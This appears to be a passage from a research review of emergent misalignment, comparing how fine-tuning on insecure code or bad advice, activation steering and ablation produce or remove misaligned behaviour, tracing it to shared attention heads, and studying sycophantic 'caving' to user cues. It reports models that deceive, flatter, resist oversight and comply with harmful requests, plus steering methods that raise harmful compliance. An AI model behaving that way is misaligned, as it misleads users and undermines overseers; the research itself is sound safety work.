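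These differences explain how both results can be correct, but they leave open how much of the misalignment itself is shared. The cleanest test would be to take one set of fine-tunes, compute both the drifts and the contrasts with and without whitening, and then ablate each fine-tune's direction in all the others. Nadaf's three fine-tunes are public and would be suitable.

Fine-tunes with similar misalignment rates can also behave differently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Fine-tunes with nearly the same rate on the standard eight questions often differed greatly in which behaviours had worsened. Two directions could therefore raise the standard rate equally but represent different traits.

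### LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code

The training method also affected whether misalignment appeared at all. On insecure code, full fine-tuning left the instruction-tuned 32B model misaligned in only 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.4% for LoRA. The data, prompts and starting weights were identical. Within LoRA, Drake and Eberstadt found less misalignment at higher ranks:

| Method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose | Insecure code | Cosine of drift with misalignment direction |
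|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | – |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | – | 10.8% | −0.10 |

Each LoRA row comes from a single run. The contrast between rank 32 and full fine-tuning held in four further seeds.

At higher ranks, the models answered more often in code, even when the question had nothing to do with programming. Code rarely counts as misaligned, but misalignment also fell among the prose answers, so the shift to code doesn't explain the drop. When a full fine-tune of a code-specialised version of Qwen was asked to reason step by step, it answered mostly in prose, and only 4 of its 243 coherent prose answers were misaligned.

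The negative cosine means that full fine-tuning moved the activations slightly away from the misalignment direction. Full fine-tuning on secure code did much the same, so the harmfulness of the code does not explain the shift. Over four seeds, the average cosine was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code.

Drake and Eberstadt explain the pattern by how much each method can change the model. A low-rank update has little room for a separate ability to write insecure code, so it strengthens a misaligned character that the model already has. Full fine-tuning has enough room to learn the narrow task separately. In support, they found that pushing the original model along the misalignment direction lowered its loss on insecure code. After full fine-tuning, the same push barely changed the loss, which is consistent with the model no longer relying on the character.

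This explanation has problems. The push also lowered the loss on secure code, by about 70% as much as on insecure code, so most of the benefit has nothing to do with harmful intent. The rank-1 model was the most misaligned but wrote insecure code only 1.4% of the time, which is odd if misalignment was its shortcut to writing such code. The model fully fine-tuned on secure code wrote insecure code nearly as often (9.7%) as the one fully fine-tuned on insecure code (10.8%). Perhaps the latter stayed aligned partly because it had learned little about writing code badly on purpose.

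The result may also be specific to this model. In Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code produced misalignment rates of at most about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Gemma-2-27B learned to write more insecure code, but its misalignment rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be chance.

Full fine-tuning doesn't prevent misalignment in every model, either. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may be closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o's representations than in Qwen's, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

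### Bad advice under full fine-tuning

Bad medical advice had a much stronger effect than insecure code. After full fine-tuning on it at 32B, the instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 22.1% of the time and the pretrained model 21.3%, compared with about 1% after good medical advice. The 7B model reached about 24%, so a smaller model can become broadly misaligned even though insecure code hardly affects it.

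One might expect the most openly harmful data to have the strongest effect, but that isn't what happened:

| Training data, full fine-tuning | Rated harmfulness of the text (0–100) | Misaligned | Size of the loss slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 66 | 6.4% | 0.106 |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% | 0.150 |

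The last column shows how strongly the training loss still depends on the misalignment direction after full fine-tuning. Unlike the harmfulness ratings, this measure ranks the four datasets correctly. But a random ordering of four datasets would be correct one time in 24, and each row comes from one seed per starting checkpoint, so Drake and Eberstadt call the measure tentative. It also requires a finished fine-tune, which could be tested for misalignment directly.

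### Steering away makes it worse

Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent misalignment by pushing the 7B model away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. This raised misalignment from an average of 24% to 50% over three seeds. Steering along random directions did not raise it, with rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

The likely reason is that training compensates for the push. Suppose the model needs an activation of 1 along the direction to predict the bad advice well, and the experimenter subtracts 4 on every pass. The weights must then produce 5 to leave the required 1:

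5 − 4 = 1.

When the steering stops, the weights still produce 5. In their 2025 work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues used the same effect in the opposite way. They added an unwanted trait's vector during training, so that training would shift the weights less toward producing the trait.

Ablation is different because it sets the component along the direction to zero, whatever the weights produce. Producing more of that component cannot lower the loss, so training does not push the weights to compensate along that direction. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated the misalignment direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code at 32B, misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they ablated a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% under the random ablation. Nadaf's ablation during training removed all the misalignment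 but also the bad financial advice the model was supposed to learn, so the two results conflict on whether ablation can prevent the broad trait and keep the narrow one. The experiments used different data, and writing insecure code may depend less on a bad character than giving reckless advice does.

Drake and Eberstadt steered against the direction, which is different from removing it, yet they conclude from the result that removing it is not a general remedy. Nadaf points out this difference and argues that it alone explains why misalignment rose with steering and fell with ablation, since the ablation worked on the same medical data with the same training method. That claim is too strong, because the successful ablation was done after training and in the 32B model. Nobody has yet ablated the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

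Steering the 7B model towards the direction while training it on code didn't make it misaligned either. This is unsurprising by the same arithmetic, because the weights don't have to produce an activation that the experimenter already supplies. Drake and Eberstadt instead take it as a sign that misalignment from full fine-tuning depends on the structure of the whole weight change.

### Erosion or amplification

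All this assumes that harmful fine-tuning strengthens something specific, which is called amplification. Under the rival account, erosion, fine-tuning only wears away the model's post-training, and the less restrained behaviour of the pretrained model returns. Giordani (2025) argued for erosion in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, using the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a version fine-tuned on insecure code.

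One test measured the probability each model gave to an answer in which a model wishes it could kill dangerous humans. This probability was very low for the instruction-tuned model and much higher, at similar levels, for the pretrained and misaligned models. Giordani also defined an alignment direction by subtracting the pretrained model's mean activation from the instruction-tuned model's. From about the middle layers onwards, the misaligned model's activations moved back along this direction towards the pretrained model's.

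But the same changes appear on harmless text. For truthful answers to factual questions, the average log-probability was −77 in the instruction-tuned model, −43 in the pretrained one and −34 in the misaligned one. For toxic answers, the values were −235, −171 and −165. Fine-tuning brought both values back to about the pretrained level or beyond. The activations also moved back similarly on both kinds of text. Giordani interprets this as a general loss of alignment, but it could equally be a loss of the assistant's usual style. Giordani did not include a fine-tune on secure code, which would help to separate the two explanations.

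Giordani found that the gradients for insecure code and for the same code with an educational purpose were often perpendicular or opposed, and took this to mean that the model learns conflicting lessons from the two datasets. However, the analysis first subtracted the mean over both datasets, which by itself makes the two group averages opposite. For example, (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine of 0.92, but subtracting their mean, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Nadaf did not subtract the mean and found that the first training step on either dataset pushed the model towards misaligned answers by nearly the same amount.

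Drake and Eberstadt tested the two accounts against each other by measuring each fine-tune's drift along an alignment axis like Giordani's and along the misalignment direction. The two axes were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of about 0.04. The study also included the missing secure-code control.

| Fine-tune of the instruction-tuned 32B model | Movement back towards the pretrained model | Cosine with misalignment direction | Misaligned |
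|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | 58.8 | +0.11 | 3.4% |
| LoRA, secure code | 62.2 | 0.00 | 0.1% |
| Full, insecure code | 123.1 | −0.10 | 0.3% |
| Full, secure code | 117.2 | −0.05 | 0.2% |

Movement towards the pretrained model did not predict misalignment. Training on secure code moved models as far towards it as training on insecure code, and full fine-tuning moved them about twice as far as LoRA but left them aligned. Only the misaligned fine-tune moved towards the misalignment direction. The results from fine-tuning the pretrained checkpoint are also hard to explain by erosion of post-training, because that checkpoint had none to lose. LoRA on insecure code still raised its misalignment rate to 1.8%, compared with about 0.4% for secure code.

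The test has weaknesses. Drake and Eberstadt computed the misalignment direction from LoRA fine-tunes on insecure code, so it's less surprising that those fine-tunes moved towards it. Their alignment axis covers everything that differs between the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, including the chat format. They trained all the models on plain text without chat markers, which may itself have pushed the activations back towards the pretrained model. That large shared movement could hide a narrower loss, such as the loss of the disposition to refuse.

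Two other studies also count against the idea that fine-tuning only restores the pretrained model's behaviour. If it did, the misaligned fine-tune should do badly on the same questions as the pretrained model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared harmlessness scores question by question for LoRA fine-tunes of two 32B Qwen models. The fine-tunes' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the pretrained models' scores, which therefore accounted for roughly 9% of the variation. The fine-tunes' average scores also mostly differed from the pretrained models'.

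*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose pretraining data portrayed AI in different ways. Some were much less misaligned than others before the harmful fine-tuning, but all became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three bad-advice datasets. This suggests that erosion is not the whole explanation, because the models with better pretraining should have had less bad behaviour to return to.

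Erosion may still contribute, since features for the assistant's character weakened in the misaligned fine-tunes of GPT-4o and in those of Vetter and colleagues. Drake and Eberstadt's two-axis test covers only insecure code, which produced little misalignment in Qwen. The test would be more informative if repeated on the medical fine-tunes, with an axis for refusal or the assistant's character instead of the broad alignment axis.

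## How alike misaligned fine-tunes are: directions, attention heads and behaviour

Nadaf's sharing index of 0.90 and Drake and Eberstadt's whitened cosines of 0.03 to 0.27 both compare directions in the activations. Two fine-tunes could have the same direction but produce it with different parts of the network, or misbehave in different ways. Experiments on other models suggest that fine-tunes on different kinds of bad advice have a good deal in common internally, but that fine-tunes with similar misalignment rates can behave quite differently.

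### Six steering vectors from three research groups

Most comparisons use fine-tunes that one group made with one procedure, which could make them look more alike than they are. In a 2025 draft on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared six misaligned fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from three sources. Turner and colleagues trained three, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Andy Arditi made a fourth, an independent replication of the medical one. Hunter trained the other two, one on malicious data and one on helpful answers full of swearing.

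Hunter extracted a steering vector from each fine-tune, and the vectors fell into three pairs:

| Fine-tunes | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Medical and its replication | 0.85 |
| Financial and sports | 0.75 |
| Swearing and malicious | 0.41 |
| Medical and malicious | −0.08 |
| Medical and swearing | −0.24 |

The two medical vectors are very similar, given that different people trained the models with different set-ups. The average of the medical vectors is 100 degrees from the average of Hunter's own two vectors. Hunter concludes that emergent misalignment has at least three independent mechanisms.

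This conclusion goes too far. A cosine of −0.24 is far larger in magnitude than the 0.016 expected by chance, so the medical and swearing vectors are related. They are partly opposed, perhaps only in tone, because bad medical advice usually sounds calm and professional. Hunter also took each vector from the layer where it worked best, and the slight differences between these layers may have lowered some of the cosines. The draft's introduction also attributes 60% to 80% of the similarity to a dominant shared component, which its results section rejects.

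The steering results also fit poorly with independent mechanisms. With all vectors at the same length, Hunter's two were 57% to 64% effective in Turner and colleagues' models, while those models' vectors were only 12% to 15% effective in Hunter's. Hunter suggests that training on a wide range of topics, drawn from random Wikipedia articles, produced more general vectors. But Hunter's models may instead be harder to steer, which these figures can't rule out because both the vectors and the receiving models changed. Comparing all six vectors in one receiving model would separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, vectors that are nearly perpendicular to a model's own can still make it more misaligned, so a low cosine doesn't establish a separate mechanism.

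### Steering with the difference between two models

Drift, the average shift in activations from the base to a fine-tune, mixes the trait with the style and format of the training data. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether drift still contains enough of the trait to change behaviour. They ran the base and the fine-tune on the same training questions without the answers, averaged the difference in activations over the tokens, and added three times this average to the base's activations at a few middle layers. They then counted coherent, harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI.

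| Qwen3.5-27B | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Steered with the insecure-code drift | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Steered with the secure-code drift | 0% | 0% |

The secure-code drift also contains whatever the model learns from reading and writing code, but it had no effect, so the insecure-code drift includes something specific to the harmful data. Drifts from fine-tunes on medical, financial and sports advice also made the base comply with harmful requests. Cao and colleagues don't report the cosines between the four drifts, so there may be one shared direction or several with the same effect.

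The tests measure compliance with harmful requests, whereas the usual test of emergent misalignment asks harmless, open-ended questions. A vector that only weakened refusal would raise compliance without making the model malicious, and earlier work that the group cites found that even random vectors can weaken refusal. This matters most for the other five models, where insecure-code drifts also raised compliance but the group ran no secure-code control.

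The table is weak evidence for Cao and colleagues' further claim that steering is more dangerous than fine-tuning. The two differ by only 3.5 points, and a second steering run with the same strength and layers gave 33.6% on StrongREJECT instead of 23.3%. Steering also used three times the drift. When the group steered the first 16 layers instead, 0.3% of answers were harmful at one times the drift and 37.4% at 2.5 times. At five times, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent.

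Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifts activations along many of the same directions for training questions and unrelated ones, which may explain why a drift measured on coding questions affects requests about crime. In LoRA fine-tunes of two Qwen2.5-32B models, they rebuilt the shift for each unrelated test question from the 128 main directions of the training-question shifts. At the question's last token, the rebuilt and real shifts had an average cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9, compared with about 0.16 expected for 128 random directions.

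The match was better for test questions whose activations already overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning. In the middle layer, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how well the shifts matched, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. How the base model represents questions therefore seems to influence how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread. This could make separate fine-tunes of one base model alike, but Zhang and colleagues compared shifts only within each fine-tune. They also didn't include a fine-tune on good advice, so the common shifts may have little to do with harm.

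### Tracing a direction to attention heads

Each attention head adds its own vector to the residual stream, so an experimenter can replace one head's contribution and leave the rest of the network running. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used this to find out which heads produce the misalignment direction. They trained three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and traced the heads in each one separately:

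1. They ran the fine-tune on 50 questions, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer gave the misalignment direction.
2. They ran the base and the fine-tune on the questions alone. At the last token of the question, in layer 23, the fine-tune's activations had a higher cosine with the direction than the base's.
3. They ran the base again with one head's output replaced by the fine-tune's, and measured how much the cosine rose.
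4. They did this for all 368 heads in earlier layers and ranked them by their average effect.

For example, if the cosine is 0.10 in the base and 0.18 in the fine-tune, a head that raises the base's cosine to 0.12 closes a quarter of the gap. The real gaps averaged 0.07 to 0.09.

Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes: heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18. Three random sets of five heads would share about 0.001 heads on average. Each pair of fine-tunes also shared seven of its top ten heads, and the full rankings correlated at 0.46 to 0.60.

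Part of this agreement may be unrelated to misalignment. Some heads may respond strongly to any fine-tuning, and Haseeb and Tahir did not trace the heads of a harmless fine-tune for comparison. They also used the same random seed for all three fine-tunes. If the seed set the starting values of the LoRA matrices, the fine-tunes started out more alike than separately trained ones usually do.

### Restoring and swapping the heads

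The ranking shows which heads move the base's activations towards the direction. To test whether these heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with the base's while it answered questions. They generated 16 answers to each of nine questions that they had not used to choose the heads. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

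| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads restored | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Restoring the top five heads led to fewer misaligned answers than restoring any of the random sets, and the number of coherent answers rose slightly. So five of the model's 576 heads account for about three quarters of the misalignment in two of the fine-tunes. The medical fine-tune depends much less on its five heads. This fits the tracing results, in which copying all five heads into the base model closed about half the gap for finance and sports but only about a fifth for medicine.

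The size of these drops is uncertain because the test used only nine questions. For the medical fine-tune, the drop was 10.6 percentage points larger than with random heads, with an interval of 1.7 to 20.2. The fine-tunes were also misaligned more often on these questions than on a broader set of 168, where the rates were 27% to 35%. Fine-tuning may have changed the random heads very little, in which case restoring them would have little effect. A stricter control would restore heads that fine-tuning changed just as much as the selected ones but that don't contribute to the direction.

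The drops come from each fine-tune's own top five, so they don't isolate the three heads that all the lists have in common. Haseeb and Tahir tested these three by swapping their outputs between fine-tunes. They measured each model's preference S, which is the average log-probability per token of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The share of the effect that a swap recovers is

(S with the other fine-tune's heads − S with the base's heads) / (S with its own heads − S with the base's heads).

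In the financial fine-tune, the average preference was 0.013 with its own heads and −0.107 with the base's. With the medical fine-tune's heads it was −0.037, so the swap recovered 0.070 of 0.120, or 58%. Averaging the ratio over individual questions gives 0.59. The other swaps recovered more:

| Source of the three heads | In the medical fine-tune | In the financial fine-tune | In the sports fine-tune |
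|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | – | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial | 1.10 | – | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | – |

The financial and sports heads are almost interchangeable on this measure, which matches the high cosine between Hunter's financial and sports vectors in Llama. The ratios vary widely around their averages, though, from 0.02 to 2.73 on single questions. On one question, restoring the base model's heads made the misaligned answer more likely in all three fine-tunes.

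The medical fine-tune wrote all the aligned and misaligned answers. For finance and sports, the direction therefore describes how those models process another model's misaligned answers, whereas Drake and Eberstadt took each direction from the fine-tune's own answers. Using the same texts for all three models probably makes the directions, and so the heads, look more alike. But the shared texts can't explain why restoring the heads reduced misalignment in answers that the financial and sports models wrote themselves. The swaps used only the prepared answers, so they don't show whether the heads are interchangeable when a model writes freely.

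In a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, restoring the five heads to their base outputs changed the model's preference by only 0.004, so these heads don't affect the preference after every kind of fine-tuning. This is only a partial check, because Haseeb and Tahir did not put this harmless model's heads into a misaligned one, which would have been a better control for the swaps.

A head's output can also change because its inputs from earlier layers change, even if its own weights stay the same. The three heads may therefore pass on a change that begins in earlier layers. As with Nadaf's persona subspace, knowing where a trait appears in the activations isn't enough to identify which weights to edit.

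### Equal misalignment rates, different misbehaviour

The misalignment rate doesn't distinguish a model that deceives people from one that insults them. Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, EMERGE, covers eight behaviours with 3,202 test items. They applied it to 104 LoRA fine-tunes, one for each combination of eight instruction-tuned models and 13 harmful datasets. For each fine-tune, they removed test items on the subject of its training data, so that if a model was trained on bad medical advice, giving more of it doesn't count towards its results.

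They measured how much of the available room for worsening each fine-tune used up. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 80% both count as 0.5. The group also trained control models on harmless data, which in nearly all cases paired the same questions with good answers.

| Behaviour | Average shift, harmful data | Average shift, harmless data |
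|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Hostility to human oversight | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The misalignment rate on the standard eight questions predicted the average of these shifts well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but predicted individual behaviours poorly. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, the behaviour on which a pair differed most had a median gap of 0.28. Testing the same fine-tune on different samples of items gave a gap of only 0.07. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour, usually deception, differed by more than 0.20.

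Many of these pairs combine fine-tunes of different base models, so some of the gap may come from the bases. The base matters, since the average shift over the 13 datasets ranged from 0.57 in Ministral-3-14B to almost zero in Qwen3.8-27B. However, LoRA could adapt the attention step in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, so the model may not be inherently safer.

Comparing datasets avoids this problem because each average covers the same eight models. The comparison shows that the training data affect which behaviours get worse. Training on insecure code and training on wrong mathematics each produced an average misalignment rate of zero on the standard questions, but insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18 and wrong mathematics shifted deception by 0.31. Training on sycophantic answers produced a slightly lower misalignment rate than training on wrong financial advice (0.17 against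 0.18), but more than twice the average shift.

Other results from EMERGE make the behaviours look more unified. Domingues and colleagues found that a single axis, along which all eight behaviours get worse together, explains 77.5% of the variance. They summarise this as an effective number of dimensions,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²),

where each p is the share of the variance along one axis. The result would be 1 if all behaviours moved together and 8 if they were independent with equal variance. It was 1.63, compared with 7.38 after shuffling the behaviour labels.

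But before this calculation, the group subtracted each dataset's average profile. If one dataset raised only deception, by 0.4 in every model, and another raised only abuse by the same amount, the subtraction would remove both effects. The 77.5% therefore describes how models differ in their response to the same data, and much of it may reflect that some models are more susceptible overall. It can't show that different datasets produce the same misbehaviour.

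The fine-tunes looked more alike at high misalignment rates. Five with rates between 45% and 48% had largely overlapping profiles, though this may only be because there is less room for differences near the top of the scale. Each fine-tune also comes from a single training run, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much two runs on the same data would differ. The judge models agreed only moderately with a human rater (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

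### Does a shared direction mean a shared disposition?

If a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, two models with the same disposition should have similar behaviour profiles. A shared direction does not guarantee this. Suppose the direction raises deception and abuse scores by 0.2 each in two fine-tunes, and the first dataset adds another 0.3 to deception while the second adds 0.3 to abuse. The (deception, abuse) profiles are then (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5). Both models have the same average score, and removing the shared direction improves both, but the first is mostly deceptive and the second is mostly abusive.

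This picture is consistent with both the interchangeable heads and the different profiles in EMERGE. It also fits the misaligned fine-tunes of GPT-4o, which all activated the toxic persona feature but misbehaved in different ways. Hunter's two fine-tunes are another example. Their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.41, but the model trained on swearing was verbally aggressive and mostly stayed helpful, while the one trained on malicious data gave openly harmful answers.

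Steering with a fine-tune's drift can also produce behaviour that differs from the fine-tune's own. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on insecure code lowered its rate of harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests from 2.2% to 0.6%, yet steering the original model with three times the fine-tune's drift raised the rate to 20.5%. The reverse happened with Qwen3.5-27B. After fine-tuning on secure code, it complied with 9.9% of the requests, but steering the base model with the drift had no effect. An average over the tokens of a question can miss changes that matter only once the model starts to answer.

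The shared directions and heads are therefore stronger evidence that the fine-tunes' misalignment has a common cause than that the fine-tunes have a similar character. A monitor that tracks them might warn developers that a fine-tune is misaligned without showing how it will behave. One could test this by running EMERGE on Haseeb and Tahir's three fine-tunes before and after restoring the heads. If all eight behaviours improved in proportion, the heads would control something close to a general disposition. If deception stayed high while the misalignment rate fell, the heads would control only the part of the misalignment that the standard questions detect.

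## Sycophancy: what the base model supplies and what post-training adds

Emergent misalignment requires harmful training data, but ordinary assistants are often sycophantic without it. OLMo-3 already had a direction for sycophancy early in pretraining, where sycophancy was measured by a judge model that scored each answer. Much of the newer work tests more narrowly whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user or another cue suggests a wrong one. The results suggest that pretrained models already have the mechanisms for this, and that post-training affects when and how strongly they are used.

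### The attention heads that follow a cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, call this behaviour caving. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, a piece of text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. There were four kinds:

- The user suggests an answer, as in "I think the answer is B".
- The prompt contains a fake earlier answer by the model.
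- The prompt mentions an irrelevant fact about the wrong option.
- The same question appears earlier as a worked example with the wrong answer.

The caving rate is the share of questions on which the model switches to the suggested option, out of those it answers correctly without the cue. In post-trained models, it ranged from 4% to 98%.

To find the heads responsible, the group replaced a head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue. They ranked heads by how many answers this corrected, then replaced the top eight together. This undid 92% of the caving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while replacing random sets of eight undid at most 8%. In Qwen2.5-14B, replacing the top eight undid only 44%, so more heads seem to be involved there.

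The four kinds of cue act largely through the same heads. Replacing heads chosen using three of the kinds still undid 81% to 98% of the caving on the fourth in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma. These heads matter much less when a model answers in its own words. On open trivia questions, replacing them corrected only 7% of the changed answers in Llama and 16% in the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

### Finding the same heads in the base

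Pretrained models can appear unaffected by cues when tested in a chat format, because most of them rarely answer correctly in that format and so have few correct answers that a cue could change. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested them in plain text. The table compares each base model with its post-trained version on questions that both answered correctly without a cue.

| Caving rate | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Base, chat | Post-trained, chat |
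|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

Post-training seems to create caving in Llama and Gemma in chat format, but it reduces caving in plain text. This may explain why an earlier preprint from the same group, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concluded that base models generally cave much less than post-trained ones.

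High caving in plain text doesn't prove that the base uses the same heads. The group tested this by copying weights from the Llama base into Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI separately post-trained from that base. The copied weights determine what six of the heads attend to and what they output. Tülu's SFT model gave the suggested answer 80% of the time before the copy and 81% to 82% after. Copying the SFT model's first twelve layers into the base raised the base's rate from 21% to 90%, so copying weights can have a large effect even though post-training leaves most of them nearly unchanged. The difference between base and assistant therefore seems to lie mostly in the heads' inputs rather than their weights.

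The most direct evidence comes from the base model with its weights unchanged. In chat format, adding eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised its rate of caving from 22% to 69%. Replacing the outputs of six attention heads identified in the post-trained model undid about half of the resulting caving, compared with 2% for random heads. The same eight texts did not have this effect when written as plain question-and-answer pairs, so the chat roles mattered.

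### What post-training changes

A little training on any assistant data can activate the heads in chat format. Gupta and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the Llama base on 200 general examples, none of which contained a cue. The resulting models gave the suggested answer 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for Tülu's SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Even models trained on 200 coding examples gave it 81% to 91% of the time. These figures overstate how often the models would cave in general, because they come from questions on which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had caved.

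These small fine-tunes are also good evidence that the mechanism recurs. The group trained eight, three on general data and five on code, each with a different sample. Replacing the eight heads found in Meta's model undid 54% to 73% of the caving in the general fine-tunes and 37% to 58% in the code ones. Replacing random heads undid at most 4%. Since none of the data taught the models to follow cues, the simplest explanation is that they inherited these heads from the base model.

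Later stages can strengthen the effect. In 12 of 13 comparisons, the final reinforcement-learning stages of Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 made cues raise the probability of the wrong option by more than before. The increase was 0.075 in one test of the 8B Tülu model. To find the source of the change, the group swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. When the cue was an answer suggested by the user, the swap moved each checkpoint's cue effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. Swapping some random sets of layers worked equally well in Tülu, but only if they included the layer with one of the main cue-following heads. New random sets that avoided all the relevant layers moved the models less than 30% of the way.

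Post-training does not always have this effect, though. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the finished Tülu 3 come from the same pretrained checkpoint, but a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 0.15 less in Meta's model than in Tülu 3.

### A steering vector that activates caving

The group also tested whether a single vector could reproduce the effect of supervised fine-tuning. They ran the base model and Tülu's SFT model on questions without cues, averaged the difference in activations at the last token, and added it to the base model's activations at layer 12. The base model then gave the suggested answer on 87% of cued questions, up from 18% and above the SFT model's 78%. Adding a random direction instead left the share at 17% to 18%.

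This vector is a drift taken from prompts in which nobody suggests an answer. It may mostly make the base model answer multiple-choice questions like an assistant, and the existing heads then follow the cue. The scoring is consistent with this reading because it counts every cued question, including those the model can't answer without a cue. Without a cue, the steered base model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the SFT model. So the test shows that a small change can activate caving, but not that the vector represents a wish to please.

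Two further vectors show why the group warns against relying on cosines. The first was the shift that the eight turns of dialogue caused in the base. Its cosine with the SFT vector was 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the layer, and adding it raised the rate to between 53% and 62%. The second was the SFT shift on general prompts that were not multiple-choice questions. Its cosine with the SFT vector was about the same, 0.68 to 0.70, but adding it raised the rate only to 28%. The part missing from the second vector apparently matters for caving, and the cosine doesn't identify it.

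### Trusting a claim and giving in to an objection

A model may follow a suggestion because it treats it as evidence, or because the user has objected to its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied these cases separately in 13 checkpoints, made up of four pretrained models and their post-trained descendants. They also separated the influence of a claim from the model's initial confidence. If p is the model's probability for each option,

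gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim.

If a model's answer leads the runner-up by 1 and a user's claim pushes the model toward the runner-up by 2, the model switches. If post-training raises the lead to 5 and the push stays at 2, the model keeps its answer, even though the claim has influenced it just as much. Post-training made the models' leads two to twenty times as large, so a model that rarely switches may still be strongly influenced.

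The base models already gave more weight to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's claim influenced them more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the claim that had more influence on the base model also had more influence on the finished assistant.

The result was different when a user objected to a correct answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." With one exception, base models gave up at most 20% of their answers at any level of confidence. The finished assistants gave up more than half of the answers they were least sure of, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave up nearly all of them. Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn to defer to claims in pretraining, and that post-training adds a tendency to give in when a user objects.

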